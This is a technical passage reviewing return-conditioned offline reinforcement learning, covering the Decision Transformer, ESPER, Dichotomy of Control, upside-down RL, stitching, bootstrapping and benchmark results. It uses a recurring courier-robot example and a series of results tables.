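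### Which requests a policy can reliably meet

Paster and colleagues also work out which requests are safe. They call a goal consistently achievable if a policy asked for it achieves it every time. The goal can be a return, a final position or anything else that one can compute from a trajectory. For a goal that occurs in the data and a policy that fits the data perfectly, they prove that the goal is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

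P(next state | start and actions so far) = P(next state | start and actions so far, goal reached).

In other words, learning that a trip reached the goal must not tell us anything more about how the environment responded to the actions.

A return of 7 fails this test for the courier whose gate sticks on three days in four. The gate is open on 25% of all courtyard trips but on 100% of those with a return of 7, so a policy that imitates those trips acts as if the gate never sticks.

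The label "went through the courtyard" passes the test because the gate is open on 25% of the trips with that label, which matches its actual probability of being open. The designer can then replace each route's label with its average return, which is 4 for the courtyard and 5 for the road, so a user who asks for an average of 5 gets the road.

### How much randomness is too much

Few environments are perfectly predictable, so it matters how quickly the problem grows. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for tasks in which each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the user subtracts each reward from the target as the policy acts, the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

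ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

The three quantities are:

- ε, which measures how close the environment is to deterministic. Every action in every state has one usual result, and the probability of a different reward or next state is at most ε.
- α, the return coverage. From each starting state, at least a share α of the recorded trajectories earned the target return.
- H, the horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode.

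The main term, εH²/α, is the product of two bounds. Over H steps, something unusual happens with probability at most εH, so if a share α of all trips earned the target return, at most a share εH/α of those trips involved anything unusual. Being misled by such a trip can lower the return by at most H points.

Suppose an unusual result occurs once in 1,000 steps (ε = 0.001), a task has 10 steps (H = 10), and 10% of the recorded trips earned the target return (α = 0.1). The shortfall is then at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If the user instead asks for a return that only 1% of trips earned, the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The same happens with 10% coverage and 100 steps, where the bound is 120 points out of a possible 100. The guarantee is useful only when ε is small compared with α/H.

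The bound describes the worst case. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct problems where the shortfall is about as large as the bound, but the shortfall will be much smaller on many tasks. The bound holds however random the starting state is, which matters for robots that begin each job with objects in different places.

Dynamic programming does not need a nearly deterministic environment, but its guarantees require that the data cover the actions the best policy would take and that the value network be able to represent the results of the Bellman updates.

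### When no target return helps

Setting a lower target return sometimes solves the problem. For example, if a policy can choose between a 1% chance of 100 points and a guaranteed 10, asking for 10 makes it choose the guaranteed payoff.

But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where no request works. One arm of a bandit pays 1 on 99% of tries, but the old policy pulled it only 1% of the time. The other arm pays 1 on 1% of tries, and the old policy pulled it 99% of the time. In 10,000 recorded tries, the results would be:

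| Arm | Tries | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

The data contains only returns of 0 and 1, and each arm accounts for half of the wins. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore pulls each arm half the time and averages 0.5, although it could average 0.99 by always pulling the good arm. A policy conditioned on a return of 0 pulls the bad arm almost every time.

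Even so, 0.5 is far above the old policy's average of about 0.02. If the designer collected new data with the improved policy and conditioned on success again, the resulting policy would pull the good arm 99% of the time. Conditioning on success fails here because a single pass over fixed data combines how well an action works with how often the old policy chose it.

### Raising the threshold

Many designers don't ask for an exact return. They set a threshold, call every trajectory above it a success and imitate the successes, as in copying the best 10% of trips. Russo compares this with the unbiased labels from his theory, which mark each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In any given state,

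gain with the threshold / gain with unbiased labels = √(I_threshold / I_unbiased) × correlation.

The action-influence I measures how much the chance of success varies between actions. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply without changing their ranking too much. If the correlation becomes negative, conditioning on the threshold makes the policy worse.

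Russo's example has 100 arms, and the old policy pulls each of them equally often. One special arm has an average payoff of 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs tend to be near 0 or near 1. If we simplify the example by giving all 99 ordinary arms the same middle-of-the-range distribution, the results are:

| Definition of success | Share of pulls on the special arm | Average payoff |
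|---|---|---|
| None (old policy) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Unbiased labels | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payoff above 0.95 | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The special arm exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time and an ordinary arm about 30% of the time, so a threshold of 0.8 improves the policy more than twice as much as the unbiased labels do. But the special arm almost never exceeds 0.99, while an ordinary arm does on about 6% of pulls. At that threshold the policy prefers the ordinary arms, whose payoffs are more volatile, and does worse than the policy it learned from. The designer can't tell from the top returns alone where raising the threshold starts to make the policy worse, because that depends on how each action's payoffs vary.

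### Averaging over similar trips

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each trip's own return with the average return of trips that show the same behaviour. It works in three phases:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It learns to choose clusters that help a second network predict the agent's actions but do not help a third network predict the environment's next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
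3. A Decision Transformer trains on the original trajectories, with these averages in place of the returns.

The clusters must help predict actions. Otherwise, the first network could put every trajectory in one cluster, which would contain no information about luck but would be useless as a label. For the courier, the ideal clusters are "road" and "courtyard".

Besides the gambling game, Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data comes from a player who always plays there. That player sometimes wins only because the opponent doesn't block. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the player earns 1 for making a tile of value 128 and nothing otherwise. The highest possible average on each game is 1:

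| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL scored lower than return conditioning on Connect Four, even though its training target averages over chance outcomes. A method that handles luck correctly in theory can still score lower than one that doesn't if its value network is inaccurate. This comparison is uncertain, though, because the results table gives return conditioning a score of 0.80, while according to the paper's text it could not average more than 0.2, which would put return conditioning below CQL. Each score also comes from only three training runs.

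The results on 2048 support the claim that more data does not solve the problem. Return conditioning did not improve when the data increased from 5% to all 5 million steps, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested average.

ESPER depends on learning to predict the environment, so it may fail where no reasonably good model is possible. Paster and colleagues also warn that training networks against one another is sensitive to its settings, and that the same data can produce different clusters. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) add in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER does not account for chance in the rewards themselves, and that it gives the same label to different behaviours with the same average return. If one group of trips passes a fountain on the left and another on the right, a policy that receives the same label for both may mix them.

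### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues avoid these problems by no longer using a return as the label. In their method, also called Dichotomy of Control, a network summarises the future of each trajectory in a code, z, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions given this code. Training imposes two constraints at every step:

MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0.

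MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The code is therefore allowed to reveal that the courier will enter the courtyard, but not whether the gate will be open. Earlier methods limited the total amount of information in the code. Yang and colleagues point out that a strict limit removes information about the agent's actions, while a loose one leaves in information about luck.

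To run the policy, the program samples many codes, estimates each code's average return with a learned value function, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. In the courier example, it would compare a code with an estimated return of 4 to one with an estimated return of 5 and choose the second, so the courier would take the road. The user no longer has to specify a return, but the method relies on a value estimate, as advantage conditioning does.

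Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's true average return for the chosen code. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the data reflect the real environment and that the networks fit the data perfectly. In practice, the method can only approximate the constraints.

They tested the method on the two-armed bandit where the old policy rarely pulled the better arm. With 1,000 samples, return conditioning pulled both arms equally often, while their method came close to the best possible average. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. When the data came from a fairly good player, the Decision Transformer did about as well as their method. When 70% randomness in the actions made the data much worse, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain copying, but their method still learned a reasonable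 policy.

The gains were less clear on simulated bodies with noise added to their movements. A version that only limited the total information in the code also generally beat the Decision Transformer. The stricter constraints helped most on bodies that were harder to control, such as the humanoid.

### Luck as noise for reward maximisers

Luck also affects reward maximisers, but mainly as noise. Suppose rain lowers the return of any courier trip by 4. The courtyard then returns 7 on dry days and 3 on wet ones, while the road returns 5 on dry days and 1 on wet ones. A learner that compares a wet courtyard trip with a dry road trip will shift its policy towards the road, which is the worse route. These errors average out over many trips, but the learner needs more data.

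In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise with a model that takes a recorded trip and predicts how it would have gone with different actions but the same chance events. Their policy gradient method uses the predicted return as its baseline. On a wet day, it would compare the courtyard's 3 with the road's 1, and on a dry day 7 with 5, so the courtyard would come out 2 points ahead either way. They prove that, under certain conditions, this baseline leaves the gradient correct on average and reduces its variance. They also find that such a model is easier to learn than an ordinary world model when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. In the courier's case, the model would have to predict how a different route would have gone in that day's weather, but would not have to forecast the weather.

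*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues that methods that spread credit over past actions automatically still confuse the agent's influence on the reward with randomness in the environment. It includes the Decision Transformer, a sequence model, among these methods.

### Upside-down learning in rounds

Upside-down reinforcement learning, in its original form, collects new data with each improved policy. Repeated data collection and training solved the two-armed bandit because the command was always success. But an upside-down agent follows many different commands and learns from all the resulting episodes pooled together.

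*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that further rounds would not fix the two-door robot. In the paper's one-step version of the problem, the success rate stays at 52% after the first round because the pool always contains equal numbers of both actions. More samples do not help either.

They also prove, more generally, that the method cannot converge to the best policy if two goals require different final actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. Schmidhuber originally recommended the method only for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in random ones.

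In random environments, conditioning ever more strongly on reward is not a substitute for fresh data either. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) compares this procedure with repeatedly fine-tuning a policy on its own actions. The two produce the same sequence of policies in deterministic environments, but not in random ones.

A little randomness does little harm in the two-door problem. If each corridor leads to the right door with probability p, the retrained robot succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)²:

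| Best possible success rate | After retraining |
|---|---|
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% |

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this pattern is general. In a deterministic environment, an agent whose first policy tries every action becomes optimal after one round, for the commands that matter to its task. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, the agent's performance is close to optimal after any finite number of rounds. To extend this to unlimited rounds, they need extra conditions, such as a single best policy or a small amount of random action mixed into the policy. These results all assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a perfect fit.

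Even when an environment is already partly random, a tiny change in its transition probabilities can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goals. Štrupl, Szehr and their co-authors construct an example. A designer who trains such an agent in a random simulator therefore can't assume that it would learn to perform equally well in a slightly different one.

### Tasks with little randomness

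Paster and colleagues describe the standard simulated running tasks and Atari games as deterministic or nearly so. The Decision Transformer's early results came from these tasks, so luck could do little to distort them. Štrupl, Szehr and their co-authors point out that many other useful environments are only slightly random, and see this as a reason upside-down methods succeed in practice. A robot arm that handles rigid objects with reliable motors probably works in such an environment, even if the objects start in different places.

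When a language model writes text on its own, such as a proof, its environment is fully deterministic. Russo shows that in deterministic environments, a policy that imitates successful trajectories exactly also visits the same states they did. In random environments it may not, because it can copy the actions but not the lucky events between them.

A conversation is different because the model doesn't control the other person's replies. Paster and colleagues list conversation, driving and navigating an unknown environment as random tasks, either because they involve real chance or because the agent can't see everything that matters. The courier's gate, for example, might follow a fixed timetable and still be random to a robot without a clock.

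In that case the designer may be able to remove the randomness by adding the missing information to the state. If a display at the depot shows whether the gate is open, the courtyard returns 7 every time on open days, and the operator can safely ask the robot for 7. On other days the operator has to ask for 5, because no recorded trip that started with the gate stuck returned 7.

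## Doing better than the recorded data

Even in a building where nothing happens by chance, an operator can rely on the courier to achieve a return of 7 only if some recorded trip returned 7. Return conditioning can easily beat the average trip in its data, because the operator can ask for a return that only the better trips achieved. Beating the best recorded trip usually requires joining good parts of different trips, called stitching, which dynamic programming can do but return conditioning generally cannot.

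### Two trips that cross

Suppose the courier serves a second building, where every route passes through a lobby, and someone has recorded two trips. We can treat each leg of a trip as one action. The courier loses 1 point per move and earns 10 points for the delivery at the end of the second leg.

| Trip | Depot to lobby | Lobby to office | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Courtyard, 2 moves: −2 | Ramp, 5 moves: −5 + 10 = 5 | 3 |
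| B | Road, 4 moves: −4 | Corridor, 1 move: −1 + 10 = 9 | 5 |

The best route goes through the courtyard and then the corridor, for a return of 7. Dynamic programming finds it by working backwards. The lobby is worth 9, because the corridor is the better route from there. At the depot, choosing the courtyard is therefore worth −2 + 9 = 7, and choosing the road is worth −4 + 9 = 5.

A return-conditioned policy has only two labels at the depot, 3 for the courtyard and 5 for the road. If the operator asks for 5, the robot takes the road, its target rises to 9, and it takes the corridor. If the operator asks for 3, it takes the courtyard, its target rises to 5, and it takes the ramp. A target of 7 matches neither trip, and recording more copies of these trips would not change that.

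The operator could get 7 by setting the target to 3 at the depot and raising it to 9 in the lobby. But the operator would have to know when to raise it, which is what dynamic programming works out. This also fails with a Decision Transformer, whose input includes the route to the lobby, because no recorded trip came through the courtyard and then collected 9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make both points with a similar example.

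Wang and colleagues, who proposed the critic-guided Decision Transformer, point out that unpredictable behaviour in the data can have the same effect as luck. The first leg of trip A has a low label because the driver later chose the ramp, so the label is weak evidence about the courtyard.

A neural network might still generalise from one trip to the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. Some recorded trips went from the start to a place where other trips set off for the goal. A small return-conditioned network that saw only the current state did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added trips that left the start in the wrong direction, the small network failed too. It had apparently succeeded by following the usual behaviour in the data until it reached the place where trips to the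 goal began, and the target return had not helped it choose the way there.

### When good trips are exponentially rare

In some cases, the old controller could have produced a trip with the right return, but so rarely that nobody would ever record one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which nothing in the environment is random. An agent has H steps and first chooses between a good room and a poor one. It earns 1 point for each step it stays in the good room or half a point for each step it stays in the poor one, and it earns nothing more after leaving. The old controller chose each room half the time, then stayed at each step with probability 10% in the good room and 50% in the poor one.

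Collecting at least k points takes either k stays in the good room, which has probability 0.1^k, or 2k stays in the poor room, which has probability 0.5^(2k) = 0.25^k. On average, 1 in 1,000 visits to the good room yields at least 3 points, compared with 1 in 64 visits to the poor room. A policy asked for 3 points therefore usually chooses the poor room.

The policy prefers the good room only when the target return is above H/2 and therefore too high to reach in the poor room. The probability that a recorded trajectory has a return this high is at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2), so return conditioning needs on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, which is 100,000 for 10 steps and 10 billion for 20.

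Dynamic programming needs only the individual transitions. About one recorded trip in 20 enters the good room and stays at least once, which shows that staying earns 1 point and leaves the agent in the same room. The Bellman equation can then reuse this transition for every remaining step. A few dozen trips will usually be enough to include it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar problem with neural networks. They recorded 100 random walks around a goal area that gave 1 point per step, surrounded by a ring that took away 1 point per step. A walk that reached the goal area usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal area, so few if any walks had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies did not achieve a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the same methods did well, although still not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL).

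### Asking for more than the data contain

If no trajectory earned the target return, the network has to extrapolate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tested the small return-conditioned network from *RvS* with three targets, where 0 stands for the return of a random policy and 1 for that of an expert:

| Body and data | Target 0.7 | Target 0.9 | Target 1.1 |
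|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre trips | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Walker, mediocre trips | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert trips | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |

Raising the target helped on the dataset that contained expert trips. On the mediocre data, it made little difference to one body's score and cut the other's by 40%. The designer can't tell in advance which will happen.

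Theory gives little reassurance about targets above the highest recorded return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounded how far the achieved return can fall short of the target. Their bound grows with 1/α, where α is the share of trajectories that earned the target. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) shows that, with high probability, 1/α for these high targets grows at least as fast as the target to the power 1.5, or as its square if returns are discrete. This does not prove the paper's conclusion that the achieved return must fall as the target rises, because a looser bound only allows a lower return.

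### The price of bootstrapping

Dynamic programming can join trips because it trains estimates on other estimates, which is called bootstrapping. An error in one estimate therefore spreads to others, and repeated updates can make it grow.

For example, suppose a robot earns no rewards at all, so every true value is 0. A network with a single weight w estimates the value of the near side of the courtyard as w and the far side as 2w. According to the Bellman equation, the near side should be worth as much as the far side, 2w, and the far side should be worth 0. The network cannot fit both unless w is already 0, so it has to compromise. If 90% of the training examples come from the near side, the new weight that minimises the squared error is

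3.6w / 2.6 ≈ 1.38w.

Each round increases the error by 38%, and the estimates grow without limit. With equal numbers of examples from both sides, the new weight is 0.4w and the error shrinks toward zero.

This network can represent the true values, but it cannot represent the results of its own updates. Guarantees for dynamic programming therefore usually assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function the learner can represent gives another function it can represent, at least approximately. Adding functions to a class can break this condition. Here, a class containing only w = 0 would satisfy it, but allowing other weights violates it. Return conditioning only needs a network that can represent the action probabilities in the data.

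Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compare how quickly the guaranteed limit on error shrinks with more data. Halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories for return conditioning, 32 times as many for a practical form of dynamic programming, and 4 times as many for an idealised form that nobody can run efficiently. These are the rates researchers have proved, and the true rates may be better.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) guard against overestimating the value of untried actions, an error that bootstrapping would otherwise spread to other value estimates. Simpler safeguards can fail. Yan and colleagues tested TD3+BC, which maximises a learned Q-value while staying close to the recorded actions, on simulated robot-hand tasks. It failed on almost all of them, and its Q-values often became extremely large during online training.

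The amount of data matters too. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that two dynamic programming methods struggled: TD3+BC was highly unstable, and IQL did worse than the Decision Transformer. Dynamic programming performed better with 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison, in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a Decision Transformer, CQL and plain copying five times on each dataset. Scores for the simulated bodies are scaled so that 100 is expert performance, and the robot-arm results are success rates in percent.

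| Task and data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bodies, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Simulated bodies, all reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated data, frequent rewards | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated data, reward only for success | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, one skilled human | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
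| Robot arm, least skilled humans | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

The drop in CQL's score when all the reward moves to the end is partly due to the test itself. Bhargava and colleagues note that giving the whole return on the last step may break the Markov assumption, which CQL relies on, because that reward depends on earlier steps that the final state may not record.

To test the effect of data quality, one experiment sorted the simulated bodies' trajectories by return and trained both methods on different shares of them, with rewards at every step. CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding lower-return trajectories sometimes harmed CQL but never the Decision Transformer.

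One study compared CQL, the Decision Transformer and plain copying on four robot-arm tasks of increasing length. With skilled human demonstrations, all three had success rates near 100% on the shortest task. As the tasks got longer, CQL's success rate fell most and plain copying's fell least. When an equal amount of random data was added, the Decision Transformer did best and copying did poorly. CQL improved, perhaps because the random data showed the results of more actions.

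Omori and colleagues reran the machine-generated robot-arm tasks with reward only for success and copied only the successful trips. The resulting policy succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer, so here too most of the lead over plain copying came from knowing which trips had succeeded.

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added IQL and tested the methods on four datasets for a four-legged body. With rewards at every step, average scores were 110.6 for IQL, 105.4 for CQL and 97.2 for the Decision Transformer. They then replaced the rewards with a single 1 for the best quarter of trips and 0 for the rest. IQL fell to 83.3 and CQL to 96.9, while the Decision Transformer rose slightly to 98.5. On the mixture of mediocre and expert trips, its score rose from 90.2 to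 120.6 even though the new labels contained less information, so a simple mark for good trips can evidently work better than an exact return.

None of these comparisons tests stitching directly. The clearest evidence comes from the mazes, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming performed far better.

### Better targets and better labels

Liu and colleagues tried to give return conditioning the ability to stitch. Their method, R²CSL, trains the policy as usual and also learns the highest return-to-go recorded from each state. At every step, the policy receives the learned value for its current state as its target, so the user doesn't have to choose one. They prove that, with enough data, this does at least as well as choosing one recorded return at the start and subtracting each reward from it along the way.

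Trip B started at the depot, so this method sets the first target to 5 and the robot takes the road. If trip B had started from a garage instead, the method would join the two trips. The robot would leave the depot with a target of 3 and go through the courtyard, then receive a target of 9 in the lobby and take the corridor.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues work backwards through each trip and replace a label with the reward plus the best label from the next state whenever that sum is higher. The courtyard's label becomes −2 + 9 = 7, and the policy now finds the best route. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. This is close to dynamic programming, since the courtyard's new label is not a return that anyone received. In a random environment, taking the highest label would also favour lucky trips, and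 Liu and colleagues leave that problem open.

IQL's lopsided average estimated the highest return at the depot as 6.83 for the original hundred trips, a return that none of them had. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried quantile regression, which can recover a recorded return such as 7. The designer has to set the quantile higher when the best trips are rarer. In a simple maze where 10% of the trips reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% did, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

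The version without relabelling raised the Decision Transformer's average on the nine standard running and hopping datasets from 74.7 to 76.5, and adding a learned Q-value raised it to about 85. The new targets alone gave very little stitching in a medium-sized maze with varied data, where the task needed it most. They raised the Decision Transformer's score there from 0 to about 3 at most, while the versions with a Q-value scored about 50.

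### Adding the policy's own trips

A policy can also outgrow its data by collecting more. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, start with a transformer trained on recorded trips and continue as follows:

1. Fill a buffer with the recorded trajectories that have the highest returns.
2. Ask the policy for twice the expert's return and let it act for one whole episode, choosing actions at random from its predicted distribution.
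3. Put the new trajectory in the buffer and discard the oldest one.
4. Label every step with the return-to-go that the robot actually received, not the one requested.
5. Train on stretches of trajectories from the buffer, then return to step 2.

The training loss is

−log(probability of the recorded actions) − λ × entropy.

Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. Training adjusts λ to keep the average entropy above a chosen level, so the policy keeps exploring. If a variation happens to earn more than before, its new label gives the network a true example of a higher return. When Zheng and colleagues left out the relabelling, performance soon levelled off at a lower score.

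After 200,000 online steps, the Online Decision Transformer's total score on eight running and hopping datasets had risen by 49.7 to 605.0, while IQL's had risen by 5.6 to 597.7. More than three-fifths of the Online Decision Transformer's gain came from one dataset, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. It hardly improved on HalfCheetah. In the simplest maze, its score rose from 53.1 to 88.5, while IQL's rose from 87.1 to 89.5.

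The method works much less well when it starts from poor data. Yan and colleagues explain why with a one-step task in which the action is a number between −1 and 1. The best action is 0, but the data contain only low-scoring actions near the two ends. The return-conditioned network learns how the action changes with the requested return, but improving on the data requires an estimate of how the return changes with the action. A Q-network provides this estimate, so a policy that uses it can follow the slope towards 0.

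They therefore added the gradient of a learned Q-value to the Online Decision Transformer's training, using a reward-maximising method called TD3. Across 12 datasets, the average final score was 88.4 with the gradient and 55.1 without it. On the four datasets from random behaviour, the averages were 66.3 and 17.6. Online training with the TD3 gradient alone averaged nearly as much overall, 87.6, but it often failed on the robot-hand tasks, where the combination kept improving.

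All these experiments started from recorded data. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no Decision Transformer trained online from scratch, and suggests that the constantly changing data would harm the policy. *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (2025) still describes fully online training of transformers as underexplored.

### Choosing a method for a given dataset

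Before training, a designer can estimate how much stitching would help. One way is to group similar states, treat the recorded transitions as a map, and calculate the best return along any path through it. For the courier's two trips, this gives 7, while the best recorded return is 5. A large gap favours dynamic programming. If there is almost no gap, copying the best trips may be enough, and a return-conditioned policy should be used only if it does better than that. Merging states that only look alike, such as two identical-looking corridors, would make the map show routes that don't exist.

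The designer has to run the trained policies to find out whether the value network will be stable and how the policy will respond to its target, because the map can't show either. Each method should get the same number of trials for choosing its settings, including the target return. Thirty trials per method are usually enough to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 50%, but distinguishing 75% from 70% takes more than a thousand.

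## Whether the achieved return follows the requested one

The target return is the main control a user has over a trained return-conditioned policy, so it matters whether the policy responds to it. For Srivastava and colleagues' spacecraft-landing agent, requested and achieved returns were closely correlated. But the correlation would be perfect even for a policy that always achieved exactly half the requested return, so a test also has to measure the difference between the two returns.

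### Measuring the gap

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, define the gap as the average, over many episodes, of

| target return − achieved return |.

Researchers take the range between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, spread seven targets evenly across it and run the policy on each. They then rescale the results so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The formula uses the absolute difference between the requested and achieved returns in each episode, so erratic behaviour counts against the policy. If the owner asks the courier for a return of 5 and it achieves 3 on half of its trips and 7 on the other half, its average return is 5 but its average gap is 2.

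A policy that ignored the target and always scored 50 would have an average gap of 28.6 on this scale. The Decision Transformer did about the same when trained on data from a single mediocre policy, with an average gap of 28.5 over four simulated bodies. Such data may not contain much to learn from, because one controller produced all the trips. Differences in return may come more from small variations in its movements, or from chance, than from distinct ways of running.

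### Why the request has little effect

Tanaka and colleagues tracked the remaining target (the requested return minus the reward collected so far) through each episode for a simulated four-legged body. It would end near zero if the achieved return matched the requested one. With the Decision Transformer, it fell in almost a straight line to far below zero, whatever the initial request, because the policy kept earning reward at much the same rate after reaching the requested return.

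One proposed explanation for why the achieved return can fail to follow the requested one is that the transformer gives returns too little attention weight. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They sum to 1, so any weight on states and actions leaves less for returns. In the network's first layer, most of the weight went to states and very little to returns. This evidence is only suggestive, because a token with a small weight can still have a large effect.

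The training loss probably contributes too, because it measures only how well the network predicts the recorded actions, and the state and history often predict them without the return. Halfway through the courtyard, the courier's next action is "move on" whatever the return label. For a running body, the last 20 steps show how fast its controller was driving it, which largely determines the next movement. When the policy is choosing the actions, a fast start can therefore lead to more fast running, even after the remaining target has dropped.

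### Giving the return more influence

Tanaka and colleagues' remedy, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT), removes the returns from the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. In an extra attention step, state and action tokens can attend only to returns, so the returns receive all of the attention weight. A small network also converts the return at each step into a scale and a shift for that step's state and action tokens.

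The average gaps over the four bodies were:

| Recorded data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent's training, from beginner to mediocre | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Half mediocre, half expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| One mediocre policy | 28.5 | 20.0 |

RADT also roughly halved the gap on three Atari games and cut it from 184.1 to 40.7 on a fourth, Qbert. It barely reduced the gap, from 36.9 to 36.3, on HalfCheetah, one of the running bodies, when the data came from one mediocre policy. A policy that always scored 50 would have had a smaller gap than either.

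RADT's scaling seems to matter more than its extra attention step. On data from another agent's training, RADT's gap averaged about 32% of the Decision Transformer's. That share rose to about 40% without the extra attention step and to nearly 60% without the scaling.

### Redundant return tokens

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the network needs only the latest return-to-go. Consecutive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so the courier's sequence 7, 8, 9 contains the same information as a current return-to-go of 9 and two previous rewards of −1. Those past rewards add nothing if the states and actions so far already show everything relevant to what happens next.

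Their version passes only states and actions through the transformer, then uses the latest return to scale and shift the output. The average score on nine running and hopping datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, though almost half of the gain came from one dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. When they hid the old returns from the original network and changed nothing else, the average was 75.3. The redundant tokens therefore did little harm, and most of the gain must have come from the new way of feeding in the return. These experiments measured only how high the policies scored, so they don't show whether the new version's return matches the requested one when the request is lower.

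Past returns can help when rewards contain information that the states lack. On simulated robot-hand tasks, a tiny movement can change the reward sharply. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang et al.) reports that scaling by the current return failed on these tasks, while attention over the whole series of returns worked. Choosing the best of eight variants for each dataset gave the method an average of 53.1 over six datasets. The best single variant averaged 48.3, compared with 32.2 for the Decision Transformer.

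### Using a critic to put responses in order

A network can respond strongly to the return and still behave worse when the user asks for more. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, train against this directly with a method called Q-ALIGN DT:

1. The policy predicts an action for the recorded return, and another after a random amount has been added to or subtracted from that return.
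2. A critic scores both actions.
3. If the higher request produced the action with the lower score, training adds the difference between the scores to the loss. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Yang and Zhang use only the order of the scores because critics trained on fixed data often get the scale wrong. But a policy that achieved returns of 1, 2 and 3 when asked for 10, 20 and 30 would have the order right, so the policy still has to learn the amounts from ordinary training on recorded returns.

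The error is the root mean squared difference between the requested and achieved returns, with targets spread across the whole range of D4RL scores. On the nine running and hopping datasets, it averaged 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. RADT had a lower error than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the nine.

QT and QCS had the worst results, at 34.2 and 32.8. These methods train a Decision Transformer partly by following the gradient of a learned Q-value, which pushes it towards high-value actions whatever return the user requests. When asked for high returns, they scored about 90 on average, compared with 76 for the Decision Transformer. Adding a Q-value in this way therefore improves the best performance but makes the achieved return follow the requested one less closely.

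Q-ALIGN DT's lead comes partly from its higher scores. With data from one mediocre policy, the Decision Transformer scored at most about 43 on HalfCheetah. If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 43 would have an error of about 30, and one that matched every target up to 43 and then levelled off would have an error of about 25. The Decision Transformer's error was 29.2, so it hardly responded to the targets, but matching every target within its range would have lowered the error only a little. Q-ALIGN DT could score 65, and its error of 12.4 is close to the 12 of a policy that matched every target up to 65 and then levelled off.

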